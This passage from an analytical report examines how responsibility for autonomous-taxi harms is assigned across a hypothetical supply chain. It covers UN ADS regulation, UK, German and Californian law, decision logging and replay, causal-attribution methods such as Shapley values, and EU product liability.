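There is still no agreed way to measure a competent and careful driver. Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about much else, but both want objective criteria, and the Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". The UN is writing guidance on this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, which treats the driver as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one approach is better. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

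If the guidance stays that open, V will draft its own test. One manufacturer might use a computer model of a driver with a fixed reaction time, and another might use crash statistics from the same streets. A taxi could pass the statistical test and fail the model-based one, because collisions with people hidden by vans are too rare to change the average much. An approval authority should ask which driver V is using as its standard and what that driver does beside a parked van.

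Monitoring indicators have a related limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of an October 2026 paper, the European Commission tested two such indicators on data from a study of human drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead was better at separating crashes from normal driving, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. V could use such an indicator to detect that its taxis follow too closely, but not to determine whether perception, R's rules or L's selector was the reason.

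### No learning in the vehicle

Sandhu and colleagues report that the new framework assumes the software will not learn inside the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. Their heading for this point is "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but an assumption is weaker than a prohibition. Still, a manufacturer whose software did learn this way would have trouble fitting it into the approval process, even if no clause forbade it.

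If the selector cannot change on the road, an identifiable employee has to decide to release each new version. This assumption therefore removes most of the basis for Matthias's responsibility gap.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a speaker at a UN session held before May 2021 raised the problem of vehicles learning individually rather than as a fleet. If each of O's 200 taxis learned from its own streets, the taxis would soon have 200 different selectors, and no single test result would apply to all of them. With fleet learning, L can collect data from every car, retrain one model, test it and then send it to the whole fleet.

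V may still need a new approval for an update. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records the position that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval itself. Draft UN guidance from 2023 was less strict. As summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it recommended that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. How strict this is depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. Retraining L's selector to save ten seconds per journey might look minor in a release note but still change how the car passes every van.

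### Three papers from October 2026

In October 2026, governments presented papers that test the idea of one manufacturer answering for one system. The register's summaries give their main points.

The United Kingdom and its approval agency, the VCA, considered approving an automated driving system (ADS) as a "separate technical unit", which means approving it before anyone fits it to a particular vehicle. Authorities already approve parts such as lights and tyres this way. For an ADS, separate approval would allow an independent audit of the supplier and avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type. The arrangement would suit a software supplier like Torc.

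The paper also lists the difficulties. The requirements are hard to split, one firm might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility would be unclear. Suppose a supplier obtains approval for an ADS that passes parked vehicles at 15 km/h, on the assumption that the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² after half a second. That vehicle would stop in 4.3 metres. A bus maker then fits the system to a minibus and limits braking to 2.5 m/s² so that standing passengers do not fall over. The minibus needs 5.6 metres, so it could not stop in time for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. Responsibility would be unclear because the supplier's ADS still matches its approval and the bus maker had a sensible reason for the limit.

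The UK and the VCA suggest a flexible approach with shared SMS requirements and validation in actual vehicles. In this example, validation in the minibus would probably expose the problem before launch. The bus maker should remain answerable for how the minibus drives, because only it tested, or could have tested, the combination. The supplier should answer for the accuracy of what it stated in its approval, including the braking it assumed. This would not settle the dispute between R and L, because the proposal is to approve a complete ADS and each of them makes only one stage.

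Japan's paper deals with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It lists as problems the limited insight into how the model decides and the difficulty of reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need requirements of their own, and only then amend the rules. The UN group that takes up this work has instructions to keep its proposals technology-neutral, so special requirements for one design may meet resistance.

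A single model would make it simpler to name the answerable party, because blame could not be shifted from R to L. But the manufacturer would find it harder to meet an answerable party's obligations to explain what went wrong and show that a repair has worked. If the model passes a van too fast, the manufacturer can retrain it on a thousand scenes with vans, but may be unable to identify which part changed. Naming a party is still valuable because it obliges someone to attempt the explanation and repair, but an authority may have to accept test results where it would have preferred an explanation.

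The Netherlands proposed an AI management system to sit alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how a firm collects data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors results. The proposal responds to approval authorities' lack of a frame of reference for auditing how developers build safety-critical AI features. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier proposal to set up a UN group on AI in vehicles described this problem.

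For V, such a system would be most useful if it extended to L. Rewarding the selector for short journeys was a training decision, and an auditor who looked only at V's offices would never see it. The Dutch paper also presents it as an advantage that firms would not need a new approval for each model update. This would be convenient and let firms ship safety fixes sooner, but it conflicts with the position from 2022. An authority should know that a firm's change control can catch a selector that has learned to put too much weight on short journeys before it stops checking each new version.

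British officials raised two smaller problems that also affect who is answerable for what. They found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer could have a duty that nobody checks. They also proposed separating four kinds of remote work: switching an ADS off, watching a fleet, giving a car information and driving it from a distance. The distinction would matter to O's supervisors, because a supervisor who drives the car remotely performs the driving task, while one who only sends it information leaves that task with the ADS. The paper raises the possibility of new rules for what the car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. V's map has a gap there too, since no alert reaches the supervisor when R's rules reject every option.

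### Who takes the driver's place

Vehicle approval determines who must show that the taxi is safe, but not who is penalized when it runs a red light, because traffic law was written for drivers and the taxi has none. Consumer Reports observes that the ADS takes on the driver's role once engaged, but software cannot pay a fine or lose its job. National laws have therefore had to make a person or company answerable in the driver's place.

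Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the "authorised self-driving entity", a firm with general responsibility for ensuring that an authorised vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The firm must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job, but it need not have built the car. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, the Act adds a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Regulators can fine either firm or order it to put things right. If someone is in charge of the car, they are generally immune from prosecution for how it drove itself.

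In the van collision, V would be the natural choice for the authorised entity and O for the operator. R and L would have no status under the Act. The Act makes it an offence for authorised entities and operators to withhold certain safety information from the authorities, but this does not seem to cover a supplier like L, whose engineers had the relevant information.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, wrote in July that the government still had to produce secondary legislation, guidance and procedures for authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The government announced in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Gardner expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical standard and the Act to provide for authorisation and enforcement.

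Germany divides the driver's role differently. Under a 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's keeper, who would be O in the example, must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone carries out its technical supervision. This supervisor is a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely and suggest ways to proceed, and the supervisor decides whether to approve one. The manufacturer's duties include assessing risks and providing training for the people who run the vehicle. EU rules, published on EUR-Lex, also require the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to document that its ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks.

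The German arrangement is a hybrid pipeline in which a person makes the final selection. That person could easily become a moral crumple zone, but the law provides some protection. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the vehicle must signal early enough when it needs a decision. Two seconds' warning before a parked van would hardly be enough. A court that examined the conduct of O's supervisor should then examine the car that gave such a late warning, and V.

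California makes the manufacturer the answerable party. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but it has force because the department issues the permits the manufacturer needs to operate.

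California defines "manufacturer" to include a company that installs autonomous technology in another company's vehicle. Without that definition, the notice for Waymo's U-turn might have gone to the carmaker, whose engineers had nothing to do with the decision to turn.

| Rules | V, the integrator | O, the deployer | R and L, the component suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, if adopted | Applies for approval; runs the SMS; writes the safety case; reports events | Supplies V with records, if V's contract requires it | Reached through V's SMS |
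| Britain | Probably the authorised self-driving entity | Licensed operator | No status |
| Germany | Assesses risks; provides training | Keeper; arranges technical supervision | No status |
| California | Receives notices; holds the driving permit | Needs a permit to carry paying passengers | No status |

All of these laws involve more than one firm, so "one answerable party" means one party per duty. The last column is much the same in every row. No authority in the table would start with R or L, though they may still have to answer to V under their contracts or to an injured person in court.

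### California and Waymo's freeway rides

California used its permit power on a larger scale on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

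The cars may have behaved this way because the perception software failed to recognise the closure, the map was out of date, or the planner treated the patrol cars as ordinary obstacles to pass. California did not have to determine the cause before it told one company to keep its cars off one type of road, and it left the company to find the fault. Officials could check compliance from the roadside without seeing any code, because the restriction concerned where the cars drove.

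Waymo's safety record did not prevent the bar. Waymo reports, from its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A regulator that looked only at the average would have had little reason to step in. Koopman and Widen's argument against relying on averages fits this case because a car that tries to drive around a police roadblock creates a specific danger to people working on the road, however well it drives elsewhere.

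The case is also easy because Waymo develops the driving system, fits it to the vehicles and runs the taxi service, so it fills the roles of V, L and O, and probably most of R's. If these had been separate firms and California had barred O's taxis, O could have taken them off the freeway within minutes, but it would have needed V to diagnose the fault and perhaps L to repair it. An order to O alone would stop the danger quickly, but the regulator would also need a firm that can change the software to get the fault fixed.

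### The case for one answerable party

The main argument for naming one party is that the public should not get caught in disputes between companies in a supply chain, as rejected borrowers in Germany did between their banks and SCHUFA. If a regulator had to establish whether R or L was at fault before it could order a change, the taxis would keep passing vans at 40 km/h while the two firms disputed the cause.

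V is also in the best position to prevent the harm, since only V saw both contracts. Penalizing R would encourage more careful legality checks, but R already checked legality correctly. V, if penalized, would have a reason to ask who was accounting for hidden pedestrians. The case for making the integrator answer for faults that arise between components therefore seems very strong.

Responsibility for faults inside a component is harder to assign, because a supplier that doesn't answer to the regulator may take less care. Suppose L could spend €200,000 on extra testing that would save V €1 million in recalls and suspended service. If V bears the whole loss, L gains nothing from the tests and will probably skip them.

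Defenders of a single answerable party reply that V can pass the loss on by contract. If L has to repay 30% of any loss that its selector causes, the tests save L €300,000 and are worth doing. But L repays only if V can prove that the selector caused the loss. If V has an even chance of proving it, L's expected saving falls to €150,000, which is less than the tests cost. V would then have to negotiate a share above 40% to make the tests worthwhile for L. Good records lower that share by raising the chance of proof.

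V could also pay for the tests itself, since it is worth spending €200,000 to avoid a loss of €1 million, but only if it knows the tests are needed. V had not seen L's simulations, so it could not have known which tests to buy. Requiring suppliers to disclose dangerous test results would therefore do more good than making them pay a larger share of the bill, and complying would cost them little.

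The contractual reply has limits. A small supplier that has promised to repay 40% of €1 million may be unable to pay, and V could then recover only what the supplier owns. A very large supplier may refuse to accept the clause, or to open its test records, if V is a small customer that needs the product. In both cases, V would carry a responsibility it has little power to pass on.

Separate approval of driving systems could help with the large supplier, because the authority could audit it directly and demand information that V cannot get. That would be a good reason to pursue the British idea despite the legal difficulty. The authority should make the supplier answerable for its own statements and test results, and keep the manufacturer answerable for how the vehicle drives. A supplier could then lose its approval for hiding a dangerous result, and the manufacturer could not avoid an order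 to stop the cars by blaming the supplier.

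## Recording each stage and tracing the cause after a harm

V can make L repay part of a loss only if V can prove that L's selector caused it, and the proof has to come from records V was keeping before the collision. If investigators know only that the taxi passed the van at 40 km/h, they cannot tell whether R's rule layer gave L's selector a choice or wrongly rejected the two safe manoeuvres, because the taxi moves the same way in both cases.

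### What the UN recorder leaves out

Regulation 185 would require each vehicle to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the British government, compare it to an aircraft's black box. It stores a time-stamped entry when the ADS takes or gives up control, starts an emergency manoeuvre, asks a person to take over, detects a collision or suffers a severe fault. A trigger such as a collision also makes the recorder save more detailed data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. By April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's recorder group had agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* mentions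 further changes to the recording specifications in June, so some of these details may have changed.

This improves on the crash recorders in ordinary cars. Chen and Hynd point out that those typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian may leave no record.

The UN recorder is good at showing whether a person or the system was driving. Chen and Hynd explain that if the system was driving, the manufacturer, or in Britain the authorised self-driving entity, would be liable rather than the person on board. Nobody disputes that the system was driving O's taxi, but R and L disagree about what happened inside the system, and V needs its own log to show that. The last column of this table follows the published summaries of the UN requirement.

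| Entry for each decision | What it shows | UN recorder |
|---|---|---|
| What each stage received, and when | Whether a wrong or late list of objects misled the later stages | Camera images and some sensor information, but no list of objects |
| Every option the generator proposed | Whether a safe option was missing from the start | No |
| The options the rule layer approved and rejected, with the rule behind each rejection | Whether the layer let a harmful option through or blocked a safe one | No |
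| The selector's score for each approved option, and its pick | Whether the pick was a near tie or a strong preference | Only the movement that followed |
| Thresholds and settings | Whether someone had changed a limit | No |
| The version of each stage | Which software to replay | Not stage by stage |
| Any human override | Whether a person changed the outcome | The operator's status and control inputs |

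Without a record of the approved set, nobody can tell a rule fault from a selector fault. The selector's scores matter more for the repair. If it scored the fast pass at 0.81 and the slow one at 0.80, a small adjustment might fix the fault. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.10, L trained the selector toward the wrong goal.

These entries take up little space. If the rule layer approves 20 options ten times a second and each option takes 500 bytes, 14 seconds of approved sets take up 1.4 megabytes, about as much as one photograph. V can therefore keep its decision log for the whole journey and save images only around a trigger.

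It is worth logging more than the last 5 seconds before an event. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends 5 seconds on the grounds that no facts show that a longer record would change any crash analysis. That may be true for reconstructing an impact, but a taxi at 40 km/h covers only 56 metres in that time, so the log could miss a remote supervisor's message from half a minute earlier, or the moment when perception first lost track of someone on the pavement.

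Images from the UN recorder will probably not be enough to rerun the perception software either. According to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference summary from June, regulators had not agreed what resolution investigators need, and the recording would probably be limited mainly to camera images. Perception software, however, combines high-resolution data from several kinds of sensor. A person may see the van clearly in an image that V's software could not use, so V should save the original sensor data around each trigger.

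Choosing the trigger is also difficult. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry associations OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and their suppliers, object to several triggers for lorries and buses. They call sudden deceleration too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months, and an unreliable sign of a crash. Manufacturers have an interest in recording fewer events, but the objection is reasonable, since a bus brakes hard fairly often. Recording only collisions would not be enough for V anyway, because V also needs a random sample of ordinary decisions to know how often R's lists contain a harmful option.

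The log is only useful if R and L trust it. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation requires protection against unauthorised access and manipulation. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also make the data retrievable through a publicly available standard interface. Neither provision would cover a decision log that V keeps voluntarily. V could send R and L a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. That would also protect V, because a gap in the records can count against a manufacturer in court.

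The UN may eventually ask for more, but V's taxis will be on the road before the deadline for its new working group on automated driving to deliver proposals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group is taking over the work on the recorder, is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver them.

### Replaying the event

With a good log, an investigator can rerun the event and exchange one stage at a time.

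1. Load the exact version of every stage and feed in the recorded inputs.
2. Run the pipeline unchanged and check that it does what the taxi did. If the replayed car waits behind the van, something is missing from the log, and the later steps will prove little.
3. Repeat the run many times with small changes in timing and sensor noise, and count how often harm occurs.
4. Exchange one stage for a reference version, leave the others alone and count again.
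5. Put the original stage back, exchange the next one, and then try the exchanges in combination.

A log cannot replace the software. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) observe that a record of events shows only which strategies could have produced it. They are writing about an agent's surroundings, but the same is true of a pipeline stage. The log shows what L's selector did with the list it received, but not what it would have done with a different one. L therefore has to keep a working copy of every selector it releases, and V's contract should specify for how long.

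Replays also depend on assumptions about the rest of the world. Once a reference selector chooses the slow pass, the recorded images no longer match what the car would have seen, so a simulator has to generate new ones. The people running the replay also usually assume that the pedestrian would walk out at the same moment and along the same path, although a real person might have noticed the slower car and waited.

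The replay's starting point can decide the result. At 40 km/h the taxi covers 11 metres in a second, so if the replay begins one second before impact, no selector can stop the taxi in time and the collision looks unavoidable. The replay has to begin before the selector chose to pass.

### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

Under the but-for test, the basic legal test for causation, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the van collision, both R's approval of the fast pass and L's pick meet this test.

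The but-for test gives strange results when something else would have caused the harm anyway. Suppose V's option generator had also offered a pass at 35 km/h, R's layer had approved it, and L's selector always takes the fastest option. If R's layer had rejected only the pass at 40, the selector would have taken the one at 35. The taxi needs about 17 metres to stop from that speed, so it would still have hit the pedestrian. Rejecting only the pass at 35 would have changed nothing, because the selector didn't use it. Neither approval therefore counts as a but-for cause, even though both options were dangerous.

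Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) offers a definition of "actual causation" that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of a harm if three conditions hold:

- The event and the harm both happened.
- Under some other setting of the surrounding facts, the harm would have depended on the event.
- No smaller part of the event would be enough to meet the second condition.

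The approval at 40 is an actual cause because it would have made the difference if R had already rejected the pass at 35. A further restriction on which settings count excludes the approval at 35.

*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Hana Chockler and Halpern, turns this into a degree of responsibility, 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the event decisive. This is essentially the 1/(N+1) score that Douer and Meyer describe. For the approval at 40, k is 1, so the degree is 1/2. For L's pick, k is 0 because the selector could have prevented the collision by waiting, so the degree is 1.

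That result favors R, but it depends on counting each approval as a separate fact. If R's whole list counts as one fact, correcting it removes both dangerous passes, so k falls to 0 and R's degree rises to 1. I see no neutral way to decide how finely to divide the facts, so the firms should agree on this in advance.

De Giacomo and colleagues assign an agent "passive responsibility" for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently. They call the responsibility "inexcusable" if the alternative would have been at least as good whatever the surroundings did. On V's assumption that people come into view at least 5 metres ahead, the pass at 10 km/h is always safe and the pass at 40 km/h is not. L's selector therefore needed no information about whether anyone was behind the van to make the better choice.

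### Dividing the harm with Shapley values

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. R and L each have a degree of 1 in the original van collision, so these figures don't show how to divide the financial cost between them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants, always produces shares that add up to the total.

Suppose R has now added V's missing rule, but a bug still lets a harmful option through in rare scenes. In one such scene, R's layer approves 20 manoeuvres, including one that is harmful. L's selector picks the harmful manoeuvre, and the taxi hits someone. V's engineers replay the scene with each combination of stages. Their reference selector picks at random.

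| Rule layer | Selector | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| As built | As built | 60% |
| As built | Random reference | 5% |
| Corrected | As built | 0% |
| Corrected | Random reference | 0% |

The engineers can repair the pipeline in two orders. If they correct the rule layer first, harm falls from 0.60 to 0, and exchanging the selector afterwards achieves nothing. If they exchange the selector first, harm falls by 0.55, and correcting the rule layer removes the last 0.05. Each stage's Shapley value is its average over the two orders:

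- Rule layer: (0.60 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.325
- Selector: (0 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.275

Together they make 0.60, the whole harm rate. The rule layer's share is 54% of the total and the selector's is 46%.

The shares depend heavily on the reference selector. The results below compare four reference selectors, with everything else unchanged.

| Reference selector | Harm with R's layer as built | Rule layer's share | Selector's share |
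|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks the harmful option | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Picks it 1 time in 100, the limit in L's contract | 1% | 0.305 | 0.295 |
| Picks at random | 5% | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| A competitor's selector that also hurries | 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |

L would argue for the competitor's selector, saying that it represents normal industry practice, while R would argue for the perfect one. L's selector behaved the same way in all four rows.

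A random reference is less neutral than it looks, because R can increase L's share by adding harmless options to the list. If R's layer had approved only 3 options, one of them harmful, a random selector would have picked the harmful one in a third of the runs. L's share would then have fallen to 0.133, again with no change in how often L's selector caused harm.

The best reference is probably a stage that only just meets its contract, because the shares then measure how far each supplier fell short of what it had promised. This choice also gives a sensible result for the original van collision. R had promised only legal manoeuvres and L only short journeys, so V could replace both stages with others that met those contracts and the taxi might well still hit the pedestrian. Neither supplier would then get a share of the harm, because the fault would lie in V's specification, which set the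 wrong requirements.

A small sample can give an inaccurate gap between the two shares. In this example, the gap equals the harm rate with the reference selector, which is 0.05 when that selector is random. If V makes only 100 runs, there is about a 12% chance that it will see two or fewer harmful runs and report a gap of 0.02 or less. The number of sets of runs also doubles with each added stage, from four for two stages to 32 for the five stages on V's map.

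### Two tests in simulated traffic

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, use Shapley values to divide responsibility for a recorded crash among vehicles. For each moment before the crash, they calculate how likely a crash would have been if some of the vehicles had switched to the safest available action while the rest acted as they actually did. The calculation assumes that every vehicle drives as safely as it can from the next moment on. They repeat this for every subset of vehicles, add up the results over time, and scale the Shapley values so that they total 1.

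The researchers rebuilt three NHTSA crash scenarios in a driving simulator. They divided the road into cells about as long as a vehicle and as wide as a lane, and gave each vehicle at most four actions: forward, forward left, forward right and stop.

| Scenario | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a stationary pedestrian | 1 for that car, 0 for the other |
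| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle | 0.5 each, and 0 for a third vehicle |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck's path | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck |

The scores look plausible, but the test covered only three scenarios, and there was no independent verdict to compare them with. The truck scored zero partly because, as Niu and colleagues explain, the model gave it no alternative to continuing in its lane, whereas a real driver could often have braked. If the model allowed the truck to brake, the score might be different. Computing time also grows quickly, from 3 seconds or less for the two-vehicle scenarios to 88 seconds for the three-vehicle one. The researchers propose first identifying the vehicles that could have made a difference, then dividing responsibility only among those. V could do the same with its stages.

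A larger experiment, from May 2026, shows how much the reference matters. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control another car in simulated traffic and make the driving system under test crash. They then replayed each collision with the other car's path fixed and a reference driver in place of the system. They attributed the collision to the system only if the reference driver avoided it.

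They used three reference drivers. The main one is a braking model that UN Regulation 157 prescribes, the second is a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver, and the third follows Mobileye's RSS rules. On a dataset of city driving, they attributed 88.7% of the collisions to the system with the first, 79.7% with the second and 97.1% with the third. The system should have avoided 73.8% of the collisions by all three standards, and none of the three drivers avoided another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the attribution depended on which reference driver the researchers used.

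I think 24% is the most useful number in the paper for anyone drafting a contract. The models disagree about roughly one collision in four, even though they are all published and two were made to represent a careful and competent driver. Xiao and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the disagreements rather than hiding them in a single failure rate.

The experiment also shows why a raw count of simulated crashes is poor evidence. Only 7.3% of the collisions from STRIVE, an older scenario generator, were attributable under the main reference. In the rest, the reference driver would have crashed too. If L's test team had used such a generator, L could fairly have said that most of the crashes were not evidence about its selector.

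The method would need changes before V could use it. It replaces the whole driving system, so it cannot separate R from L. The tests included only vehicles. The reference drivers can brake but not steer, which is probably one reason the main attribution rate fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. A reference driver who brakes only for people already in view would hit someone who steps out 5 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h. The method could therefore fail to attribute the van collision to the taxi, even though a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the van.

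### Asking a language model to read the log

Replays are slow. A language model can look for the cause in the log instead, but this was unreliable when Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They used failure logs from 127 systems, each a team of language model agents. Each log was labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and it named the right step 14.2% of the time.

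The models in that test are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a method that gets the agent wrong almost half the time is no basis for deciding which firm pays. A language model's reading of the log is more useful for choosing which steps to test in a replay. Text-based systems are also easier to replay than cars, because the saved messages already contain most of the inputs. An engineer can correct the suspected step, run the rest of the task again several times, and see how often it succeeds.

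### Why a causal share is not a legal share

Like Porter and colleagues, De Giacomo and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal responsibility, which leaves open what else the law requires. Niu and colleagues say their scores leave out the law and conventional norms. In the U-turn scenario, the car and the motorcycle each scored 0.5 because either could have prevented the crash by stopping. But under traffic law, a driver making a U-turn usually has to give way, so a court might well put most or all of the blame on the car.

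The pedestrian raises the same problem. If V's engineers add the pedestrian to the Shapley example as a third participant, with staying on the kerb as the reference behaviour, the pedestrian's share is 0.208, which is 35% of the total and equal to the rule layer's share. The formula does not take into account whether the pedestrian was careless. It gives walking into the road the same share as approving a dangerous manoeuvre because preventing either one would have prevented the harm.

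The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a person in a moral crumple zone is held fully liable despite contributing very little to the outcome. Evidence of a low causal share would then help the defence of someone like O's remote supervisor.

Each share is also assigned to a stage, but a court has to decide which firm is responsible. If R's layer approved a harmful option because V had edited one of the layer's settings, the rule layer's share of 0.325 would not be evidence against R. V would need its map, the contracts and the log of settings to find out whose mistake it was.

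Some of the most important facts will never appear in a replay. For example, L's test team had watched the selector pass vans at speed and told nobody at V, which may matter far more to a court than whether the selector's share was 0.275 or 0.30.

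## Deciding who pays under European product liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. Under Article 10(1), the pedestrian would have to prove only the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, not that anyone was careless or that L's test team kept quiet about its simulations. L's silence may still matter afterwards, when the firms argue over who bears the cost.

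### Which taxis the new rules cover

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (Article 2). The 1985 directive that it replaces still governs older products (Article 21). Suppose V delivers 150 of O's 200 taxis in autumn 2026 and the other 50 in January 2027. All 200 run the same software, but someone hit by one of the first 150 would have to rely on the old rules, which contain no right to see the manufacturer's evidence and no presumptions about defects. People also disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

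A big enough software update might bring an old taxi under the new rules. Under recital 40 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the final text before signature, a product that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning counts as newly made available when the change happens. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. Under Article 4(18), product safety rules determine which changes are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, the change must affect the hazard and also alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Retraining L's selector for shorter journeys might qualify, but no court has tested this yet.

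The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer update, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the number of countries that have finished to at least four, while Januschewsky found no government bill before the Austrian parliament on 4 December. In a country that is late, the pedestrian would have to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

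Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old directive. The Law Commission began a review of product liability law in 2025.

### Product, component or related service

Software is a product under Article 4(1), whether it runs on a device or in the cloud (recital 13). R's rule layer and L's selector are therefore each a product. Once V builds them into the taxi, they are also components (Article 4(4)).

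Whether R has supplied a product could depend on the form in which it delivers its rules. Recital 13 excludes information, including the mere source code of software, from what counts as a product. If R sold V a written list of traffic rules and V's programmers turned it into code, R would probably have supplied only information, and V would be the only manufacturer of the rule layer. A file of model weights is harder to classify, because the recital lists AI systems as software but weights do nothing until another program runs them.

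Article 2(2) also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If V had built the taxi around a selector that university researchers gave away on those terms, the pedestrian could sue V, but not the researchers, for a defect in the selector (recital 15).

A "related service" is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as a live traffic feed for a navigation system. It also counts as a component. O's remote supervision might qualify, since the taxi cannot receive a remote stop without it, but people do most of the supervising, so a court might not consider it a digital service. If it qualifies and V authorised it, V would have to compensate people harmed by its failures, and O could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

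The type of harm can also rule out a claim. Only natural persons can recover, and Article 6 allows them to claim only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. O could not claim for the damaged taxi or lost fares. A refused loan like OQ's would not qualify either, because the directive does not cover purely economic loss (recital 24).

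### Whether the taxi was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7(1)). Recital 30 makes this an objective test, based on what the public at large is entitled to expect. The public doesn't know about V's contracts with R and L, so the suppliers' compliance with those contracts is not a defence here, just as it is not one under the UN's careful-driver standard. The taxi in the collision was very probably defective.

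Two of the circumstances that courts must consider are especially relevant to R. The first is the foreseeable effect on a product of other products used with it (Article 7(2)(d)), which for R's layer include the selector. The second is whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm (Recital 33), failed to do so (Article 7(2)(i)). A rule layer that V bought to block dangerous manoeuvres is similar to an alarm, but the comparison is weaker under R's original contract, which required only legality.

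Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning (Article 7(2)(c)). According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. If a taxi had taught itself to squeeze past vans on O's streets, V could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had programmed it to do so. The same argument would fail for the rover programmer in Matthias's example. This rule narrows the liability gap. Because L froze its selector before delivery, the question would arise for V's taxi mainly when L retrains the selector and V installs the new version.

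V can repair its taxis without admitting that they were defective. Neither a better version (Article 7(3)) nor a recall (recital 34) by itself makes the earlier version defective. Without these rules, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would be used against it. However, V cannot protect itself by warning about parked vans in the manual (recital 31). A court may also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective (recital 30). If V lost one case about the selector, people injured by other taxis from the series could use the result.

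### Whom the pedestrian can sue

V is liable as the taxi's manufacturer (Article 8(1)(a)), and its liability extends to defective components that V integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. R and L are liable alongside V if their components were defective and made the taxi defective (Article 8(1)(b)). The pedestrian therefore does not have to work out which stage failed before suing V.

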